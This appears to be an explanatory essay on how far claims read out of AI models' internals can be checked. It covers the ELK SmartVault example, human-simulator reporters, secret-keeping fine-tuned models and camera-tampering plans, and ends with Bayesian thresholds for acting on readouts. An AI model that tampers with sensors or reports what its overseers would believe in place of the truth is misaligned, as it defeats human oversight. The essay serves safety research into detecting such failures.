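# How verifiability sets the guarantee needed for knowledge extracted from AI models

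## Reading knowledge out of a model and the problem of honest reports

A neural network that predicts something well has learned regularities from its training data that nobody wrote into it, and some of them may be facts that no person has noticed. These regularities are stored in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and affect its activations (the numbers it computes in turning an input into an output). Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand both. A readout is a claim obtained from a model's weights or activations rather than from its ordinary output. The word also refers to the method that produces the claim.

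In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments in the blood, and they proposed fragment length as a marker of the disease. In a second, imaginary readout, a tool that reads an AI system's activations reports that the system's plan for guarding a building is safe. The plan is too intricate for anyone to follow.

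A laboratory can check the marker by measuring fragment lengths in new patients and seeing whether they separate the sick from the healthy. This requires neither the model nor the tool, and if the hypothesis is wrong, the loss is the cost of the study. No such test exists for the plan, so anyone who acts on that readout is relying on it alone. People could carry out the plan and watch, but by then any harm would have happened, and if the plan involves tampering with the cameras, they may see nothing wrong even afterwards.

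### Microscope AI and its instruments

The blood-marker study is an example of microscope AI, in which people train a predictive model, study its internals to learn about the world, and decide for themselves how to use what they learn. The model itself takes no actions. Hubinger (2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* as his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get translations, but a microscope would give them an interface to the linguistic knowledge that the program must contain to translate as it does.

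Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act, and he put more weight on other uses of interpretability, especially auditing models before release. According to Hubinger, Olah also guessed that models would become easier to interpret as they approached human performance, because their concepts would grow crisper, and then harder once they surpassed it, because their concepts would become alien. If he is right, models become harder to interpret when they represent the most knowledge that people lack.

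*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several results of this approach, including new chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters, and previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell expresses. People can check both findings, grandmasters by trying the concepts in games and biologists by examining more cells.

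The instruments differ in the work they require from the people using them. Attribution traces an output back to the inputs or internal components that contributed most to it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, using labelled examples, to test whether the activations carry information about a property they chose in advance. A probe picks up correlations, so it can find a property that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then have to work out what each feature represents.

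Goodfire used all three on the Alzheimer's model. Probes showed that the model carried information about both fragment length and methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA that earlier research had tied to the disease. They did not show which of the two the model used. A sparse autoencoder combined with attribution then identified nine features that accounted for most of the classification performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to dominate.

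A more recent tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) traces the design to Pan and colleagues in 2024. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples and tested them on models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to keep a secret. In one test, the secret was a word that the model would hint at but never state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

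That is a large improvement, but the oracle still fails four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and tend to answer even when confidence is low. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not help much, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* finds that an oracle's written confidence does not reflect the uncertainty signal in its activations.

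### The reading link and the world link

A readout can be wrong if either of two links fails. The reading link is the match between the readout and what the model represents, and the world link is the match between what the model represents and the world. In the Alzheimer's case, the reading link would fail if the model had ignored fragment length. The world link would fail if the model used fragment length only because of an accident in how the samples were collected. Goodfire calls this second danger the "interpretability-to-biology gap": the tools identify what drives the model's predictions but cannot distinguish disease biology from an artefact of the data.

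*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formally distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. Suppose a model is asked about a variable Y, such as whether the sun shone yesterday, and answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, according to the model's own picture of the world and given what it has observed, no other value of Y is more probable than y. For example, a weather model whose only wind gauge has jammed at zero, and which has no evidence of the fault, would give an honest but false answer if it reported no wind on a windy day.

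The world link tends to improve as models do. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if a model has enough information to work out Y, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Nothing similar holds for the reading link. A more capable model has a better picture of the world, but the tools for reading that picture are not necessarily any better.

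The reading link can fail even when the information is there to read. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, each to hold one secret word and give hints about it without saying it. An activation oracle trained only on the original model recovered the exact word in 94% of cases, but an oracle trained on the secret-keeping copy itself recovered it in only 35%. Probes could still find the word in the second oracle's own activations, so the oracle had taken in the information but failed to report it. With copies that refused to discuss the secret at all, every oracle did worse and the gap was smaller. Bersia and Gaintseva could measure this failure because they had planted the word. Someone who reads a model to learn something new has no known answer to check the oracle's reports against.

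An experiment can avoid the difficulty by testing both links together. In its follow-up, Goodfire built a small statistical classifier without the large model, using only fragment-length measurements. The team fitted it to data from the original group of 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the marker could be barely useful or excellent. Classifiers that used only the kinds of marker already in the literature scored 0.55 and 0.54.

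If the score had been 0.5, that number alone would not have shown whether Goodfire had misread the model or the model had relied on an artefact. This hardly matters to someone who wants a blood test, because the hypothesis fails either way. A readout could also misdescribe the model but name a real marker by luck, and it would still pass the test. The experiment tests only a specific claim about the world, in this case that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's in a new group of people. That claim now has some support, but Goodfire says laboratory work is still needed to establish whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease process.

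### The SmartVault

When no experiment is available, the reading link has to be reliable without one. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world, including facts its questioners cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on making powerful AI systems safe. A solution would secure only the reading link. If the model is mistaken about the world, even a perfect report of what it represents would repeat the mistake.

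Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators designed to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

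Some sequences of actions produce a video that looks fine because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The owner sees the same picture in each case. But the predictor has to get the video right even for a sequence that ends with a picture of a diamond pasted over the lens, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, which is the fact the owner is missing.

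So ARC adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and is trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is a readout in the sense used above. People can train it only on situations where they are sure of the answer. To create such situations, ARC suggests letting a weak AI system run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious to people watching. ARC hopes that a reporter trained to answer correctly in easy situations will also answer correctly in hard ones.

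Two quite different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of these places contains it. The human simulator uses almost none of the predictor's representation. It works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video, and reports that conclusion.

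The training labels cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let s be the predictor's internal picture of a situation, a the sequence of actions and v(s) the video it predicts. The direct translator answers a question q with T(q, s), which is whatever s implies. The human simulator answers with H(q, a, v(s)), which is whatever a person would infer from the actions and the video. The training set contains only situations where that person gets it right, so H equals the truth in all of them. If the predictor's picture of these situations is also right, T equals the truth as well. Both reporters then match every label, and because the training loss measures only the mismatch between answers and labels, it is the same for both.

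The direct translator and the human simulator start to give different answers when the system finds a plan that fools people. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe, because a person would believe that.

None of this proves that training would produce the human simulator rather than the translator, and Christiano and colleagues say the outcome is not obvious. The predictor has already worked out the situation, so translating the result may be the most natural way to answer. But people made the labels, so imitating people is in a sense the exact rule that generated the data, which favours the simulator. Mistakes in the labels also favour the simulator, because it reproduces them while the translator is penalised for answering correctly.

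Better labeling increases the range of outcomes people can judge correctly, but it doesn't cover all of them. ARC considers having a person operate the vault and label the outcomes, because someone who devised a trick can label it correctly when an onlooker would miss it. It also considers giving people AI assistants that improve their understanding. But a reporter that simulates the better-informed person also fits the larger training set perfectly, and it fails on whatever that person would still miss. ARC's example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

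Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge correct, whether the evaluator is a person watching a video or something else. In their example, a model learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and these differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

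The same ambiguity affects the tools of microscope AI. A probe trained on plans that people have labeled safe or unsafe may find the direction in the activations that represents "safe", or the one that represents "looks safe to people". A sparse autoencoder is trained without these labels, but someone has to name its features by looking at examples. A feature for real safety and a feature for apparent safety would be active on the same examples wherever that person can judge safety correctly, so the person couldn't use those examples to tell the two features apart.

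The distinction still shapes new work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, including that quality in the model's input, and then asking at deployment for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The ideal evaluator that the model extrapolates may still approve false answers.

### What an ELK-strength guarantee promises

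An ELK-strength guarantee is assurance that a readout matches what the model represents, even where no human could detect an error and regardless of how the model works inside. Without the first condition, the human simulator would qualify. The second rules out methods that work only because of how one particular network represents things. For example, a probe may read a model faithfully because that model happens to store the relevant fact along a single direction in its activations, but the next model may store it differently.

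ARC applies the second condition strictly. One researcher proposes a training method, and another looks for any plausible way a model could work that would make the method produce a bad reporter. A single such case defeats the proposal, however unlikely the case is. ARC is this strict because it worries that a method that works for human-level AI systems might stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to develop another.

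The guarantee is more modest in scope. Christiano and colleagues count a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it represents the fact that makes the answer wrong. They call this the narrow version of the problem. It includes questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" but excludes border cases, deeply confusing situations, and cases where the model is mistaken about the facts.

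High average accuracy does not guarantee that a readout is right in the cases people cannot check. Suppose a readout judges 10,000 plans. People can tell by inspection whether 9,900 of them are safe. The remaining 100 all look safe, but 10 are harmful. A human simulator judges 99.9% of the plans correctly but passes the 10 harmful ones that people would miss. Nobody would see these errors in its accuracy score, because labels exist only for the 9,900 plans people can judge, and on those the human simulator and the direct translator both score 100%.

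Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles show that this kind of concentrated failure can arise without any special effort. They failed to recover the word that appeared throughout their own training, but often recovered other words from other models. A tester who tried only those other words would have rated the oracles fairly well.

The blood marker does not need so strong a guarantee. Even if Goodfire's reading of its model were wrong more often than right, testing on the next group of patients would still separate the good hypotheses from the bad. The reader of the imaginary plan has no such test and does need the guarantee, but no one can yet provide it. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a model's behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, and they offer no other method that can.

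## Grading how far a claim can be checked

Most claims that could be extracted from a model fall between the blood marker, which a laboratory can test, and the vault plan, which nobody can test without carrying it out. In 2020, a year before he and his colleagues posed the ELK problem, Paul Christiano proposed dividing information into accessible and inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can get it by checking directly or by what he called transfer, and inaccessible otherwise.

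### Accessible and inaccessible information

People can check a claim directly if they can test it using information they can already access. They can check a prediction of what Alice will say by listening to her, but they cannot check a claim about what she is thinking. Randomised experiments let them check claims about what she would do in other conditions, but only if they can create those conditions.

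Transfer happens when a model that gives accessible answers also gives correct answers to other questions. For example, if the simplest way for a model to predict the next minute, hour or day is to simulate the physics accurately, the same simulation might also work for a year ahead. Christiano thought this kind of transfer was dicey, and he did not know whether long-range predictions were accessible. He was more doubtful about transfer to questions about Alice's thoughts. A model may need a good picture of her thoughts to predict her words, but describing them in terms people understand would take extra machinery that training on her words does not build.

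Christiano defined accessible information as the smallest set closed under direct checking and transfer. The set starts with what people can observe. It then grows to include whatever they can check using its members, or get from them by transfer, until there is nothing left to add.

Requiring the smallest closed set excludes claims that support only each other. Suppose an AI system reports that a sensor works, and the only evidence that the report is honest comes from that sensor. A closed set could include both claims, but the smallest one doesn't, because neither claim can be reached from independent observations.

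In Christiano's other examples, a person can notice that they are coughing but not the state of their immune system, and can read a bank statement more easily than they can establish how much money they really have. Because the inaccessible fact helps to explain the accessible one, a model trained on the accessible one may come to represent both. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer of Christiano's idea, adds that microscope AI has the same problem, because the models people study with it will probably use complex internal information that is hard to extract.

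Christiano noted that some things are easier to check than others, but he only needed to know whether people could test a claim even once during training. Someone deciding whether to act on a readout needs finer grades, and cannot count transfer of accuracy as a check. The year-ahead forecast may be right because the simulation still works at that range, but nobody can tell from the forecast whether it does. How often accuracy carries over in practice is a separate, empirical question.

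### Simple hypotheses and complex intuitions

Many scientific claims are also about things nobody can observe directly. Physicists inferred the existence of electrons from the behaviour of larger objects, and sometimes the only reason to believe a theory is its record of good predictions. Christiano was not especially worried about scientific hypotheses, because they are usually extremely simple.

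He was much more worried about complex learned intuitions, such as a feeling that Alice dislikes you, that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. People can often justify such a feeling only by saying that it belongs to a large group of intuitions with a good track record. Choosing whichever intuitions fit the data best starts to resemble machine learning, and the winning hypothesis is more likely to be one that nobody understands or that behaves badly.

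Simplicity affects how much a successful test covers. If one short equation predicts the motion of the planets, each correct prediction supports the whole equation. A learned intuition may consist of thousands of partly separate associations, and any test checks only some of them. A programmer's good record at judging colleagues' code may depend on associations that are useless for judging code from an AI system.

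The same difference exists within the Alzheimer's study. "Fragment length predicts the disease" is a short hypothesis that researchers can test in one new group of patients. The large model's diagnosis of a particular patient is more like an intuition, since it may depend on many features at once.

### Neptune and the telescope

Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction between observable and latent variables. A variable is observable for an agent (a person or an AI system) if the agent has immediate access to its value when making a particular decision. All other variables are latent for that decision. A variable that is latent for one agent can therefore be observable for another, or become observable later.

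Their historical example is Neptune. Astronomers inferred that the planet existed and roughly where it was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune remained latent for them until 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the formal model of Friedl and colleagues, the telescope adds an input to Galle's decision.

A latent variable can still be checkable. Just before his observation, Galle could not see Neptune, but he had a telescope and a predicted position to point it at. An astronomer with the same prediction in 1546, before telescopes existed, could not have tested it, so the claim would have had a much lower grade.

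More data does not always make a claim easier to check. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that sends its operator all the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator cannot interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may estimate the shapes of nearby objects much better than the operator can from the same data. The operator could still check one of those estimates by going to the object and measuring it with a tape measure.

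### Six questions to ask about a claim

For any claim read out of a model, the person who has to act on it can ask:

1. Does a test exist that does not rely on the model?
2. What does the test cost?
3. How noisy is the result?
4. Does the answer arrive before the decision?
5. Can people run the test without irreversible harm?
6. Could the model or its plan influence the test?

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a partly similar list to predict how easily people can train AI to do a task. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and when checks take seconds, cover many solutions at once, have little noise and rank solutions by quality. Someone with a single claim doesn't need to check it in seconds or in bulk, but does need to ask about irreversible harm and outside influence, which are not on Wei's list.

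A claim can be tested only if people can say what result would count against it. "This policy is good for the country" can't be tested until someone specifies which outcomes matter and when to measure them. How practical the test is then depends on who is checking the claim, since a laboratory has the resources to run tests that a patient can't.

Repeating a test reduces random noise. Goodfire's follow-up had a wide confidence interval because it tested only 25 people. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about 100. But repetition does not remove an error that affects every trial in the same way. If a hundred people watch the same doctored video, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

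Whether a claim can be checked in time depends on the decision as well as the claim. A forecast for next year is easy to check if the decision can wait a year, but someone who has to act on it tomorrow can't check it before acting. Carrying out a plan also tests it, but that test is useless if the plan's failure would be a disaster.

The last question, whether the model can influence the test's result, is the easiest to overlook because a test can do well on all the others and still be worthless. The SmartVault's camera is cheap, sharp, instant and harmless, but a plan that interferes with the camera determines what it shows. By contrast, the model that suggested fragment length has no influence over the DNA in a new patient's blood, though it might gain some influence over the result if the researchers also let it choose the patients or analyse the measurements.

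The grade should follow the worst answer, not the average. A high grade means a test can settle the claim before anyone relies on it. A medium grade means a test can give substantial evidence in time but leaves real doubt, and a low grade means the evidence is weak or indirect. A claim gets no grade if no independent evidence can arrive before the decision.

### Splitting a compound claim

Many claims combine parts that deserve different grades. "This drug is good" could mean that the drug binds to its target protein, that it helps patients, and that it does no serious harm decades later. Chemists can test binding in days. Testing whether the drug helps patients requires a clinical trial, which is slower, more expensive and noisier. Doctors have to decide whether to prescribe the drug before any test can show its effects decades later.

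Suppose a drug is 80% likely to bind, 50% likely to help patients if it binds, and 90% likely to be safe in the long run if it does both. The probability that the drug is good in all three ways is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. If a conclusive laboratory test shows that the drug binds, the probability rises to 45%, and if a conclusive trial then shows that it helps patients, it rises to 90%. More tests of binding or benefit cannot raise it, because the only remaining doubt is about long-term safety. People can check a readout that the drug is good up to that point. Beyond it, they have to rely on the readout or on other indirect evidence.

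Splitting the claim also shows which test to run first. If a few days of laboratory work show that the drug does not bind, the whole claim fails and there is no need to pay for a trial.

Testing a whole system is a poor way to check its parts. In a comment under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) describes a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that has to work the first time. The product fails if any part is wrong. If each worker independently gets their part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, the probability that a particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to 1.6%, so the failure is only weak evidence about any one part.

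People can split a claim by listing everything that must be true for their decision to be right, then finding the earliest observation that could show each item to be false. It helps to separate claims that something exists from claims that it doesn't. One run of a program may be enough to confirm that it has a particular bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every line and every possible input.

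The table applies the six questions to eight claims. The grades are judgements, and they could change with the decision or the available instruments.

| Claim | Independent test | Cost and noise | In time and without lasting harm? | Open to influence? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula linking two properties of a knot holds for every knot | Calculate examples, then look for a proof | Examples are cheap and exact; a proof may take years | Yes, if its users can wait for a proof | No | High |
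| A compound binds to its target protein | Laboratory test | Days of work; little noise if repeated | Yes | No | High |
| A program crashes when its input is blank | Run it on a blank input | Minutes; almost no noise | Yes, on an isolated computer | Rarely | High |
| DNA fragment length predicts Alzheimer's disease | Measure it in new patients | A new study; noisy in small groups | Yes | No, if people run the study | Medium, rising with more patients |
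| Inflation will be above 3% in a year | Wait for the official figure | Almost free; little noise | Only if the decision can wait | Slightly, if people act on the forecast | High for those who can wait, low for others |
| A program has no security holes | Expert review and trial attacks | Expensive; cannot cover every input | Partly | Yes, its author can hide a flaw | Low |
| A plan will not tamper with the camera | Inspect the plan, then the camera | Inspectors may miss an unfamiliar trick | Inspecting the camera comes too late | Yes | Low, or none if nobody understands the plan |
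| A policy will leave people better off in a century | None before the decision | Does not apply | No | Yes, the policy could change how people judge it | None |

The knot formula gets a high grade, even though it may never be proved, because a single counterexample would refute it and nobody has to rely on it in the meantime. The forecast has a better test than the blood marker, but the result comes too late for anyone who must decide this month.

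All these grades measure how well people can check the claim itself. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls this output-focused verification, in contrast to process-focused verification, which examines how the output was produced. When people cannot check a claim about a plan or a distant outcome, they have to examine the process that produced the claim. An ELK-strength guarantee would be about that process.

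### Whether checking is easier than generating

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that this is a very general principle. If so, many of the claims that AI systems produce would deserve high grades for checkability. Leike wrote the essay to defend OpenAI's approach to alignment research, which depended on people evaluating AI systems' work.

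Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a split second. An unreliable AI system could be useful for problems like this because its wrong answers are easy to reject. But NP includes only problems with quick checks by definition, so it is not evidence of how common such problems are elsewhere.

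Leike therefore adds everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He also cites an experiment in which separate committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

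This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree because they all missed the same mistake.

Leike acknowledges exceptions, such as that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and that shoppers cannot tell what a nutritional supplement contains without expensive laboratory equipment. He warns that checking may be much harder when someone has designed the work to fool the checker. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who does not know this will miss the attack. If people cannot safely run suspicious code, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it. These caveats correspond to the questions about influence and irreversible harm.

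In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Success in checking their work today is therefore limited evidence that people will be able to check the work of more capable systems.

Wentworth rejects the principle as a general rule. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. Since buyers do not know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix those flaws. He expects people who delegate research to AI systems to have the same trouble.

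He gives the example of choosing the fridge that best fits his long-term values. He does not know how to write a test for this, and even a mathematical proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. When he outsources code, stating exactly what he wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code himself.

One commenter on the essay replies that buyers have limited time and can still benefit from a product with undiscovered faults. Another points out that a reviewer who finds some work unclear can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the danger is work that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. This commenter thinks a good reviewer rarely makes that mistake. That may be true of ordinary code, but a human simulator's errors are the ones that people would feel sure about.

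Leike's examples give good reason to assign high grades to solutions to well-specified problems and to reports of particular flaws. Leike (2023) says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug is much easier when someone points to the faulty line than when he has to find it himself, but that people who check bugs this way may still miss other problems in the code.

Wentworth's examples show how people can grade a claim too highly by testing only the properties they thought of. Someone can measure a fridge's temperature and noise and still not know whether it is the best one for them, so the grade for "this fridge is quiet" should not carry over to "this is the best fridge for me".

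Someone who already has a claim needs to know whether they can check it well enough before they act, not whether checking it is easier than generating it. Wei's example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose and would take years to test, but a health agency that can wait for the results can still check it. Reviewing a large program for hidden flaws may take far less work than writing it, but the reviewers may not find the flaw that matters before the program goes into use.

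## Calculating how reliable a readout has to be

A readout is good enough if its claim is at least as likely to be true as the decision requires. The calculation depends on whether people can test the claim before deciding.

### Claims that people can test

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up for true claims than for false ones. For a claim that a readout has flagged as true and that has then passed a test:

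final odds = base-rate odds × readout's likelihood ratio × test's likelihood ratio

The base rate is the share of candidate claims that are true before anyone consults the readout. The formula holds if the readout and the test make their errors independently, so that a false claim the readout marks as true is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the test.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate markers for a disease, and 1% of them are real. A readout flags 50% of the real markers and 5% of the false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10. The laboratory's test passes 80% of the real markers (its power) and 1% of the false ones (its false-positive rate), so its likelihood ratio is 80. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an actual readout.

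The readout flags 50 of the 100 real markers and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 9% of the flagged markers are real. When the laboratory tests all 545, 40 real markers and about 5 false ones pass, so 89% of those that pass are real. The formula gives the same answer, since 1/99 × 10 × 80 gives odds of about 8 to 1. If the markers that pass then go through a second independent test of the same quality, 99.8% of those that pass it are real.

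More than nine in ten of the candidates this readout flags are not real markers, but using it still saves the laboratory most of the testing. The laboratory runs 545 tests to find 40 real markers, or about 14 tests per marker. If it picked candidates at random, it would need 125 tests per marker, because only one candidate in 100 is real and the test misses a fifth of those.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same reasoning to scientific research. Let R be the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, 1 − β the power of its studies, and α their false-positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α). For the flagged markers, R is 10/99 and the formula gives 89%.

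In his example, investigators test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten have a real link. If the study has 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result makes the odds of a real link 12 times higher. A variant that tests positive still has only about a 0.12% chance of a real link, because only about 1 in 10,000 of the tested variants has one.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that his model gives even good studies too little weight, which makes his argument that most published findings are false partly circular. They dispute his assumptions, not Bayes' rule. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that the model also simplifies by treating every hypothesis as either true or false. A marker can be real but too weak to be useful, so a laboratory has to decide how strong an effect must be to count as true before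 it can estimate a base rate.

### What a passed test secures

Suppose the readout is worthless and flags 5% of real and false markers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It flags 5 real markers and 495 false ones. The laboratory runs 500 tests and finds 4 of the real markers, which is again 125 tests per real marker found. About 5 false markers also pass, so only 45% of the markers that pass are real.

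Only about 1% of false claims pass the test, and passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80, whatever the quality of the readout. But the share of passing claims that are true also depends on how many of the tested claims were true to begin with, so passing doesn't guarantee that a claim is probably true.

A second test raises that share from 45% to 98.5%, so a laboratory with a worthless readout can make up for it with more testing. But more testing can't recover the real markers that the readout never flagged, which number 50 of the 100 with the useful readout and 95 with the worthless one.

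The laboratory can also use the formula to calculate how reliable the readout has to be. Suppose it wants 90% of the claims it accepts to be true, which means odds of 9 to 1. With one test, the readout needs a likelihood ratio of about 11 (9 × 99 / 80). With two tests it needs only 0.14, so the readout could flag false claims about seven times as often as true ones. With no test it needs 891. A readout that flags half of the true claims could then flag at most about one in 1,800 of the false ones.

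### When the readout and the test share errors

These figures all assume that the readout's errors are independent of the laboratory test's errors. Suppose the readout has picked up an artefact of how one hospital stored its blood samples, and the laboratory tests the flagged markers on samples from the same hospital. The false markers might then pass the test 10% of the time instead of 1%. About 50 of them would pass along with the 40 real ones, and the share of real markers among those that passed would drop from 89% to 45%, the same as with a worthless readout.

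Using a second AI model as the test can save money, but that model may share the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models judging other systems' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

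*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Anyone who multiplied the nine judges' likelihood ratios together, as if they were independent, would be badly overconfident on those 51 items.

A laboratory also weakens its test if it repeats the test and accepts any marker that passes at least once. With ten tests per flagged marker, nearly 10% of the false ones get through, and only 51% of the accepted markers are real. Requiring at least two passes out of ten brings that share back up to 96%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows the same pattern for published studies. One positive result among many attempts is weak evidence, but several are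 strong evidence, provided that the studies are independent and large enough and that nobody hides the negative results.

Findings become much less reliable when investigators report results as positive that should have been negative. Ioannidis models this bias as u, the share of those should-be negatives that are reported as positive. In the marker example, a u of 10% lowers the share of true findings from 89% to 43%. Better instruments would help only a little, because even with no chance errors the share can't exceed R/(R + u), which is about 50% for the flagged markers (Ioannidis 2007, replying to Goodman and Greenland).

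### How sure a person has to be before acting

Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, both measured against not acting. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if

p > L / (B + L)

Equivalently, the odds that the claim is true must exceed L/B. If the possible loss is ten times the possible benefit, those odds must be better than ten to one.

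Doctors use this rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile when no further test is available. Their formula is 1/(1 + B/H), which replaces L with H, the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of a cancer before they start chemotherapy.

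The condition compares the odds with L/B, so the odds from the marker example also equal the largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the benefit.

| Tests passed | Useful readout: chance the claim is true | Largest loss worth risking | Worthless readout: chance the claim is true | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.1 × B | 1% | 0.01 × B |
| One | 89% | 8 × B | 45% | 0.8 × B |
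| Two | 99.8% | 650 × B | 98.5% | 65 × B |
| Three | 99.998% | 52,000 × B | 99.98% | 5,200 × B |

A laboratory deciding whether to run its first test has very little to lose, so 9% can be enough. Testing a flagged marker is worth the money if a real marker is worth more than the cost of about 14 tests. Someone deciding whether to treat patients based on the marker has much more to lose and should wait for further tests.

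When a decision has no test behind it and L is a thousand times B, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. A person who made 1,000 such decisions at a probability of 99% would gain B 990 times and lose 1,000B ten times, for a net loss of about 9,000B. Even two passed tests in the marker example would not be enough to reach the 99.9% threshold.

Bayes' rule can't supply B and L. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify an AI system only if a statistical bound on its failure rate is below an acceptable level, and it calls the choice of that level a normative decision. It compares this to aviation, where experts deliberated for decades before settling on one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. People may also weigh losses more heavily than gains. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it.

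### Establishing a low error rate by counting

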